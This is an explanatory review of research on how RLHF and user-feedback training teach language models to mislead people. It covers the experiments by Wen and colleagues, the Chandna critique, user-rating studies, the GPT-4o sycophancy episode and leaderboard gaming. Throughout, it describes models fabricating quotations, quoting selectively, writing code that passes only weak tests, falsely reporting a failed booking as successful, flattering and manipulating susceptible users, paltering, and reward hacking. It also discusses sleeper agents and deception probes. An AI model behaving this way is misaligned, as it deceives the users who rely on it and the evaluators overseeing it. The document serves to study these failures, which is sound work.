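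Evaluators had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage, but most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length. Evaluators therefore had to search for the relevant part, and an argument with a plausible quotation could let them skip the search. They had ten minutes for each program and could write their own test inputs and run the code. The interface blocked copying so that nobody could paste the program into ChatGPT.

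Each evaluator rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as acceptance, so 50% ("unsure") counted as rejection.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for any other verdict. For programs, they earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict with 75% confidence, $2 for being unsure or for a wrong verdict with 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence. Someone with no idea whether a program works can therefore expect $5 from a fully confident guess and $2 from admitting uncertainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. But the payments don't favor acceptance over rejection.

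The researchers assigned items at random and didn't tell evaluators which policy had produced each output. No evaluator saw the same question twice, so none could use what they had learned from one policy's answer to judge the other's.

### Which questions count

Each comparison covered 250 questions or programming problems. On 200 of them, the two policies were both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. On the other 50, only one policy was right. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval and error rates for a typical mix of questions.

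The sampling implies that both policies were wrong on about 100 items per comparison, and the false acceptance rate covers only these items. Each question had only two options, so when both policies were wrong, they had chosen the same answer. The evaluators therefore saw the same wrong answer from both policies, and only the argument differed. The comparison is less controlled for programs, because two wrong programs can have different faults, and one can be much closer to working than the other.

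### Results

False acceptance rose by between 18 and 24 percentage points:

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs, two-test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
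| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value for the rise in evaluators' error | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

*Evaluation error* is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, in either direction. It reached 58.5% with the task-specific reward, which is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

These figures also show how the accepted-error share changed. Adding the approval rate to the evaluation error rate counts every correct answer once and every accepted error twice, so subtracting the correctness rate and halving the result gives the accepted-error share. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and evaluation error by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8. The accepted-error share therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2, or 9.3 points. Correctness barely changed in the other two settings. If it didn't change at all, the accepted-error share rose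 by about 11 points with the task-specific reward and 14 points for programs. In all three settings, people who relied on accepted answers would have been worse off after training.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators had caused the result. They compared each person's error rates on the two policies using a paired t-test, which gave the p-values in the table. The evidence is weakest for programs, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

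The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If each output received one verdict, the difference between two acceptance rates on 100 items has a standard error of about 7 points, so each rise could easily be 13 points larger or smaller. The tests also cover only variation among evaluators, and a second training run with the same reward might have produced a more or less misleading policy. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported major bugs in the training code that may account for much of the effect.

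The evaluators don't seem to have put less effort into the trained policy's answers. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's output (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

After RLHF, evaluators also more often accepted wrong answers to questions with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in acceptance with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare a program free of bugs. The pay scheme makes this explanation more believable, since evaluators gave up expected pay to express doubt rather than report full confidence.

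### How wrong answers to questions passed

The researchers also read the arguments and the evaluators' written reasons. They describe individual cases but don't count how often each type occurred, so the cases show how evaluators could miss an error but not which type mattered most.

Both policies made up evidence, but the trained policy's was more believable. One question was why a doctor could examine an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. Both chose the wrong answer, that Parks's disguise was too good, and made up a quotation from the doctor to support it. The initial policy's quotation ended in nonsense ("You're a human being at all"), and the evaluator rejected the answer. The trained policy produced a fluent account of the doctor patting Parks on the back and declaring him a fine specimen. The evaluator accepted this and wrote that the evidence directly supported the answer.

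In other cases the trained policy quoted selectively. Asked whether beings called the Belphins were robots or aliens, both policies wrongly answered aliens. The initial policy quoted an irrelevant line about people being happy. The trained policy quoted the Belphins' statement that they came "from beyond the stars". Checking that the quotation was real would not have exposed the error, because robots can also come from beyond the stars.

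Training also made arguments more consistent. One question was whether some robots felt protective or neutral towards humans, and both policies wrongly chose neutral. The initial policy mentioned that the robots' makers had programmed them to be kind and helpful, and the evaluator noticed that this supports "protective". The trained policy left this out and quoted a passage about predictable, obedient machines. The evaluator called that argument relevant and logical.

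The remaining cases involve faulty reasoning that sounds plausible. In one, the trained policy's answer was that hybrid open-access journals use "green" practices and full open-access journals use "gold" practices, with the same reason given for both, that authors can pay to make an article open. The same fact can't support both labels. The evaluator accepted the answer with 75% confidence and remarked that the two terms needed defining.

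### A program that passed every test its evaluator wrote

One APPS problem gives a string of words separated by underscores, with some words inside parentheses. The program must report the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them.

The initial policy's program reads only the first line of the input, which contains the string's length, and never the string itself. It failed the evaluator's first test and every test in the full APPS suite.

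The trained policy's program reads the string one character at a time and keeps a running count of letters. On the input `ab_(cd)_` it correctly reports a longest outside word of 2 letters and one word inside. But it has two basic faults:

- It records a word's length only when an underscore comes next. For the input `hello` it reports a longest word of 0 letters instead of 5.
- It counts a word as inside the parentheses only when a parenthesis comes next. In `(a_b)` it finds one word instead of two, and in `ab(cd)` it counts both words as inside.

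An evaluator whose test inputs happened to have an underscore after every word outside parentheses, and a single word inside each pair, would see only correct results. In the experiment, the program passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator marked it correct with 100% confidence, but the program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests.

This program is still better than the one it replaced, which passed no tests. The evaluator misjudged the trained policy's program more badly partly because it was closer to correct. In this case, training for approval produced some real progress, enough to satisfy a short check.

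Another case Wen and colleagues describe had the opposite outcome. The problem gives an array of 1s and −1s and asks, for various ranges, whether some rearrangement of the array would make the range sum to zero. The initial policy wrote a short, clearly named function, and the evaluator quickly found the mistake in it. The program passed 58.3% of the full tests. The trained policy's program passed 26.8%, coincidentally the same as in the previous example. It has no helper functions, sorts the queries and runs through nested loops while adding up the array in its original order. It also prints the answers in the sorted order, which may not be the order of the questions. The evaluator couldn't easily follow the code and relied on some tests, all of which the program passed.

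The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions on average than the initial policy's, and higher *cyclomatic complexity*, a measure of the number of separate paths through the code. The reward depended only on two tests, so neither feature earned any reward directly. One possible explanation is that the reward did not favor readable code.

The trained policy's programs were also less likely to contain faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In a problem about giving change at a cinema, the evaluator immediately spotted this fault in the initial policy's program. The trained policy's program avoided it and passed five tests, though it was still wrong. Avoiding such faults is good programming, but when other errors remain, it removes an easy sign that the program is wrong.

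This mixture makes the rise in false acceptance harder to interpret for programs than for questions. Some wrong programs had errors that were harder to detect, while others were closer to being correct. An average test score for the wrong programs before and after training would help separate these effects, but Wen and colleagues give scores only for individual examples.

### A control trained on correctness

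Reinforcement learning might make errors more convincing regardless of what it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained the same initial policies with rewards for true correctness. The question-answering policy was rewarded only for choosing the correct option, and the programming policy only for passing every APPS test. Human evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 items in each task.

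Correctness improved, so the training method could teach the tasks with a suitable reward. The false acceptance rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. A developer who compared policies by approval alone could therefore have chosen the more misleading policy over the more accurate one.

The programming control is the more informative one. Both programming rewards came from running tests and differed mainly in whether the program had to pass two easy tests or all of them. Evaluators of the control's programs became more confident and better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely). This supports the view that the weakness of the two-test reward caused much of the harm.

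The question-answering control changed two things at once. Its reward was accurate, but it was also unaffected by the argument, so training did not reward the policy for writing better arguments. Evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as rejection. The control therefore can't show what would happen if developers rewarded arguments and could judge them reliably.

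### A detector for planted deception

If people can't see an error in the text, a detector might find a sign of it inside the model. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The AI company Anthropic described one in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, for example by writing vulnerable code, when a trigger appears.

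The basic method needs very little data. Researchers record the model's activations for a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new output's activations lie along it. On sleeper agents, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would reach 50%.

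Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations. They searched over the model's layers and several training settings, but even the best result was little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained model. They concluded that a detector's success against planted deception is a poor guide to whether it will catch unintended sophistry.

The failure doesn't prove that the model's activations contain no sign of the error. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets a similar near-chance result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. The choice of training examples can also greatly affect a probe's performance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes fitted only on compliant contexts had AUROCs near zero in some deceptive ones, while probes fitted on a mixture of both had perfect scores.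 This held even for a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely.

But the two kinds of model may also differ in what a probe can detect. Anthropic found that a sleeper agent's activations clearly reveal whether a prompt will trigger misbehavior, but left open whether naturally occurring deception would look similar. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that probes built from contrasting instructions pick up deceptive intent. A policy that guesses an answer and argues for it fluently may have neither that intent nor any internal record that the answer is wrong, in which case a deception probe would have nothing to detect.

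Natarajan and colleagues also found that matching probes to particular types of deception could raise the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. A probe trained on accepted errors might therefore do better, but developers would first need reliable labels for those errors.

### Limits of the design

The experiment tests policies of about the same size, once before training and once after, so it can't show whether false acceptance keeps rising under more optimization pressure or how the effect changes with policy strength. A stronger policy might earn its reward by being right more often, or it might write better arguments for wrong answers. Models with 7 billion parameters are also far weaker than the models leading developers now train, and they often failed at these tasks.

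The evaluators' skill and time were fixed as well. Wen and colleagues note that more or less capable evaluators, or feedback richer than a verdict of right or wrong, might produce different results. Three minutes is very little time for a 5,000-token passage, so the 65% and 70% false acceptance rates are poor estimates for someone who reads the whole passage. The short limit is more realistic for paid raters with many items to get through.

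Finally, none of the evaluators had AI assistance. In the notation used earlier, the experiment measures how training changed u, the unaided false acceptance rate, but not m or h. If assistance caused no new mistakes, the share of accepted errors that remain with assistance would have to fall by 33–38% to offset the increases in the table. How hard that would be depends on the error. A text search of the passage would expose an invented quotation, but the Belphins' line about the stars would pass that search, so a critic would need to understand the story to object to it.

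## Re-running the experiment: the code, the corrected result and the authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues planned to extend this result to AI feedback, and began by running the published question-answering code with the Chatbot Arena reward. The results that need no human evaluators were close to those Wen and colleagues had reported, with the reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly. In each run, however, the trained policy ended up giving a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting checkpoint released with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

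It is unclear whether the policies in the human study behaved the same way. In the published examples, trained policies answer with both letters, but these answers could come from runs with different rewards. Either way, a policy that gives the same letter for every question is not using the story, and there was a possible explanation for this in the code.

### What the policy and the reward model could see

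The training code gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 accepts 4,096 tokens, so some stories had to lose their endings, but the limit could have been about 8.5 times as high.

To estimate how often the relevant part was missing, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions. It could usually answer the questions when given the full story, getting 95% and 92% right, respectively. But the instructions required the shortened text to settle the answer "unambiguously", so a beginning that only favored one option counted as insufficient.

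Given these figures, a policy that answered every settled validation question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. The original policy started at about 52%, which left very little room for improvement, so the finding that RLHF did not make answers more accurate was close to inevitable.

A policy can do somewhat better than that figure by using clues in the wording of the options. This may be why accuracy improved in Wen and colleagues' control, which was rewarded for true correctness, if it used the same shortened stories. They took the improvement as a sign that their training code worked. It suggests that the optimizer worked, but they could not tell from it that most stories had lost the part needed to answer the questions.

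The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned to predict human verdicts without seeing any stories.

A reward model in this position can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it can only score arguments by how closely they resemble those people accepted or preferred elsewhere. These reward models therefore had little basis for scoring correct answers above wrong ones, though they could still score fluent arguments above clumsy ones. The policy often had no relevant passage to quote, which is a simple explanation for the invented quotations in the published examples.

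### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a policy with these problems fixed, again using a general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. To fit the story in, they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which accepts about 128,000 tokens. They also had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy chose an answer and then justified it.

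The new prompts also changed the task by describing a checker that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story word for word, and by telling the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. The corrected reward model therefore had a simple form of assistance as well as the missing story.

| Run | Model | Story given to policy | Story given to reward model | Accuracy before and after |
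|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, answers first | Beginning only | None | about 52% → about 50% |
| Re-run of original code | Llama 2, answers first | Beginning only | None | falls slightly |
| Corrected | Llama 3.1, reasons first | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |
| Truncation restored | Llama 3.1, reasons first | Beginning only | None | stays near 50% |

In the corrected run, reward and accuracy rose together, and the policy chose the two answer letters fairly evenly. The training curve shows accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, but part of that gain may come from the policy learning to finish its answers within the length limit. An accuracy of 36% is worse than guessing between two options, which suggests that some responses contained no usable answer. Chandna and colleagues also noticed that early in training the policy sometimes reached the limit while still reasoning.

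Because they changed the model, the researchers also had to retune several settings by hand, including the learning rate and the KL penalty, which controls optimization pressure. The corrected policy may have trained under more or less pressure than the original. Each run took about three days on eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and the researchers say a tight academic budget was part of the reason they did not test every change separately.

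### Putting the truncation back

They ran one test to separate the effects. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories again and hid the stories from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance. The corrected run used the same model and the same order of reasoning and answering but reached 72%, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

The test fits less well with another of their claims, that the reward hacking they observed was "entirely due" to missing information. They define reward hacking here as a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy. If missing information were the whole cause, removing the information again should have brought the reward hacking back, but it didn't. Something else in the new setup, either the newer model or the revised prompts, was enough to prevent it, and no run tested the two changes separately.

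Chandna and colleagues respond that the original result is fragile either way, because it may not hold for other models if the newer model made the difference, or with even slightly more realistic prompts if the prompts did. This criticism is reasonable, but it is different from the claim that missing information explains everything. The missing information could have been necessary for the original result without being sufficient. Running Llama 2 with as much of each story as it can accept would help to show whether it was necessary.

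The definition of reward hacking also makes this test less reassuring than it sounds. A policy that guesses will score about 50% however good its arguments are. In the original experiment, accuracy with this reward fell by only about two points, so the label "reward hacking" depended on whether a score near chance fell slightly or held steady. A policy could earn more reward at constant accuracy just by arguing better. That would not count as reward hacking under this definition, but it would be unintended sophistry if the arguments also persuaded people.

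### Nobody judged the corrected policy's errors

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that a run without reward hacking should be less likely to mislead evaluators, because a policy generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, as Wen and colleagues' hypothesis assumes. But a more accurate policy can still make more convincing errors, and 28% of the corrected policy's answers were wrong.

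Suppose those errors became as convincing as they did in the original experiment, where training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised the false acceptance rate from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total in the corrected run, so the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from about 24% to about 20%. People who relied on accepted answers would be somewhat better off, even though evaluators had become much worse at catching errors. This calculation combines numbers from two different setups, so it only illustrates why the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether evaluators became worse at catching errors.

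The rise may be smaller after the correction, because a reward model that has access to the story and discounts unverified quotations should penalize invented evidence, which was one of the ways the original policy misled people. Selective quotation would be harder to penalize because the quoted words are in the story.

They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, which produced the paper's largest rise in false acceptance, 24 points. They see no reason why it wouldn't have the same problems. The code supports this view, since the task-specific reward model was missing the stories both during its own training and during reinforcement learning. However, nobody has measured the effect of correcting it.

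### The programming task

The code for the programming task has milder problems. It limited each problem description to 384 tokens, which truncated roughly a third of them (35% in Chandna and colleagues' summary, about 30% in their more detailed account). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to write dense code to stay within this limit, and that people found this code harder to follow.

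In a longer version of the analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, Chandna and colleagues add that a policy that can't see the whole problem might write more complex code to cover cases the missing text could contain. Helper functions use up tokens, so a tight token limit could explain why the trained policy wrote fewer of them. But extra branches use up tokens too, so the limit doesn't readily explain why the code also became more complex, though the missing text might.

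Nobody retrained the programming policy. Chandna and colleagues only measured how many problems and reference solutions exceeded the limits, and confirmed that the starting checkpoint solved about 35% of the test problems, similar to the original figure. In the forum version they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems accounted for most of the effect on programs.

Two features of the original experiment support that caution. First, the two-test reward was incomplete, but it depended on what the program did, whereas the question-answering reward models had no access to the evidence. Second, false acceptance rose much less in the control trained on the full tests. If the control had the same length limits, those limits alone can't have produced the full effect, though they could still have made it larger in combination with the weaker reward.

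The limit on program length could also have inflated the effect for a reason unrelated to readability. A program that reaches the limit is cut off and will usually crash, so an evaluator can reject it almost immediately. If the initial policy often ran over the limit and training made it stay within the limit, evaluators would accept more wrong programs after training because fewer of them were incomplete. Anyone with the original outputs could check this by counting the unfinished programs and recalculating the rates without them.

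### The authors' reply

The forum version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that the conference version leaves out. They defend the shortened stories as realistic because popular reinforcement learning libraries, including the one they used, commonly truncate inputs. They add that the largest AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but many others may not.

This shows that truncation happens, but not that developers would accept it at this level. A company that shortens a few long documents still trains mostly on questions its model can answer. In this experiment, truncation made most of the questions unanswerable, and the code could have included several times as much text without changing the model. The reply gives no example of a production system that works under similar conditions.

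Wen and colleagues' reason for hiding the story from the reward model is more substantial. People with limited time can't check a long text for every answer, and the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the full story either. But a person with limited time can still look something up. The evaluators in their study could search the passage for a quotation, whereas the reward model couldn't check anything.

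The comparison with the debate experiments has a similar weakness. Chandna and colleagues point out that the study behind the task-specific reward gave judges other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opposing debater. The reward model received neither, so it was most like a judge in consultancy without the quotation tool.

Wen and colleagues also dispute that they made the misbehavior intentional. They describe the work as a *model organism*, an experiment in which researchers deliberately create the conditions for a problem in order to study it. They say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, but that they never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly. They accept that intent is a matter of degree, but argue that the reward model's flaws differ enough from human weaknesses for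 the effect on people to count as unintended.

This is a reasonable defense of the word "unintended", since nothing in the code rewards deceiving a person. The reply is harder to reconcile with the paper's claim to study sophistry that emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", or with the contrast it draws with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited. If Wen and colleagues left the information out deliberately, their experiment resembles that earlier work more than readers would have realized. If it was an oversight, the effect was unintended, but the training was still far from standard.

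Readers had little chance to judge this from Wen and colleagues' paper. Chandna and colleagues say that it mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story. They are right about the truncation but slightly overstate their case on the story, because an appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the answer options, and the policy's answer and argument, with no story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so most readers would assume that the table left out the story for brevity in both places.

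### What remains of the result

No published study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a corrected policy, and researchers still rely on the original. In November 2026, Naboulsi called it the closest prior result to a study of made-up citations. If the deception probe was tested on question answering, the shortened stories may also help explain why it failed, because a policy trained mostly without the relevant passages had little chance to learn when its answers were wrong.

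On the question-answering task, the errors in the training code don't invalidate the human measurements, which show that evaluators who had the passage accepted more wrong answers from the trained policy. The experiment therefore shows that a policy optimized against a reward model with no access to the evidence can learn arguments that mislead even people who have access. That could matter wherever developers train a model on questions it lacks the information to answer and reward it without checking its sources. But the increases of about 24 points are not good estimates of the effect of ordinary RLHF. The failure to improve accuracy shouldn't be generalized to RLHF either, since accuracy rose by 23 points once the policy and the reward model had the stories.

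The original finding is less damaged for programs. Its statistical support was the weakest of the three settings, and the length limits may have inflated the 18-point rise. But the reward's main flaw, that it ran only two easy tests, was deliberate and openly described, and incomplete tests are common in real programming. The result is moderate evidence that training against a partial check makes wrong programs more likely to pass human review, though some may pass because they are closer to being correct.

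## Training on users' ratings, and what deployed models show

Chandna and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary RLHF with paid annotators from Wen and colleagues' experiment. But they accept that optimizing for human feedback has already led deployed AI products to mislead people. They attribute this to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid annotators.

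### How users differ from paid annotators

Unlike paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and rate the answers they are assigned, users rate answers about their own lives when they feel like it, often with a single tap. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart, or "Love Reaction", to about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly, so they are weak evidence that an answer was correct.

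Neither users nor annotators can check everything. Users may not see what an AI agent did on their behalf, and they often rate advice before seeing its consequences. A further weakness of user ratings, according to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, is that the policy can adapt to the person who will rate it, because a conversation reveals a lot about the user. The policy usually has no information about an individual annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

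Users may also want to hear that they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favored truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this explanation in three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were only slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

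A flattering answer isn't always wrong, and neither is a persuasive one, since true claims can change people's minds. To show that people accepted wrong answers, a study also needs gold labels, which much of the evidence on user ratings lacks.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and optimized it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated the users with other language models because repeated trials with real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. In each round, they generated conversations between the model and the simulated users, then trained the model on those the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

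| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user | Flattery |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it | Acceptance of a false statement |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks | Persuasion |
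| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views | Flattery |

The booking task comes closest to producing convincing errors. The tool's error message confirms that the booking failed, but the user can't see that message, much like the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' example. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and also in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

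Not every therapy user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran versions in which only some users did, down to 2%. The policy learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, but behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. The descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

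Averages can hide this kind of failure. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained policy scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped falsely claiming success and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Theory predicts this pattern for training with an imperfect critic.

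When the researchers let the policy reason privately before it answered, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Reading this reasoning might therefore reassure a supervisor.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they call the feedback in the risky-action setting unrealistic. Their experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a few susceptible raters, but not how many real users would reward such behavior.

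### Ratings before and after the consequences

People may rate advice differently once they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could be used to make training safer.

Their main task is an online shop. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer can't see the features and has to ask. The customer then buys one product or none. The purchase has a known value, which the researchers call *true utility*:

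- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer required
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

In ordinary RLHF, customers rate the chatbot right after the conversation. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), they first learn whether the purchase met their requirement. A larger language model played the customers during training and supplied the preferences. Satisfaction rose under both methods, but true utility rose only with hindsight and fell below zero with immediate ratings. With RLHS, the chatbot can still raise a customer's expectations, but it can't change the simulated outcome, so it gains less from false promises.

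The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two trained versions of the chatbot, with half of them assigned to each.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

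This is good evidence that real people accept wrong answers, because the answers can be checked against the product data and a bad purchase shows that the customer relied on bad advice. The first row is the most worrying because a developer with only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that served customers well and one that misled them.

The human study didn't include the chatbot as it was before either kind of training, so only the simulations show that training on immediate ratings made it worse. Participants also chose from a few set questions and read pre-generated answers. Hindsight helps the rater only when consequences become visible or someone can simulate them well. A buyer finds out quickly that a television lacks 8K resolution, but a subtle bug may go unnoticed for years.

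### Indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second study by the same group, examined what the shop chatbot had learned. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers controlled what information the chatbot had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it said that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

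| What the chatbot's data showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%. Training hadn't confused the chatbot about the facts. When the researchers asked it about a feature in multiple-choice form, the probabilities it gave still tracked the truth much better than its sales talk did. They summarize this gap in a *Bullshit Index*:

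index = 1 − |correlation between the model's probability that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its internal estimates, and an index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Some of that rise may reflect how often the trained chatbot answers yes, because claims that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

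The shop chatbot had the facts and contradicted them, unlike the policy in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment. There might therefore be more for a deception probe to detect.

Training also made *paltering* more common. Paltering is misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss it. The drop in true utility associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after, compared with 0.53 for unsupported claims after RLHF. These figures are less certain than the feature claims, because an AI judge decided what counted as paltering, and people who did similar labeling agreed only slightly.

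### Ratings from real users

Han and colleagues tested training on user ratings with Meta's live chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in whether this reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

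The smaller weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the larger by 28%. If the starting rate was about one heart per thousand messages, the larger gain is roughly one extra heart per 3,600 messages. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model learned to add sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

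The experiment is rare in combining real users with several levels of optimization pressure. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The experiment provides evidence of charm and flattery, but it can't show whether the answers became less accurate, because the scores came from other reward models and there were no gold labels for errors.

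The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

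Before release, offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of rating that had helped train the model.

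OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good. Its account is useful because it is a developer's own explanation of a failure at very large scale. But the account doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings or report how many answers were wrong, so the episode is evidence of flattery rather than of convincing errors. The flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI reacted within days, whereas convincing factual errors might have lasted much longer.

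### Public leaderboards

One of Wen and colleagues' rewards came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on models' answers. A high rank there brings press and industry attention, which gives developers a reason to optimize for those votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from about two million of the site's comparisons and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

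This amounts to best-of-N sampling with whole models as the candidates. Some of the gain is luck, which improves a model's rank without making its answers any more convincing. When the researchers submitted the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries.

Training on data from the site changes a model's answers. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from the site.

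| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

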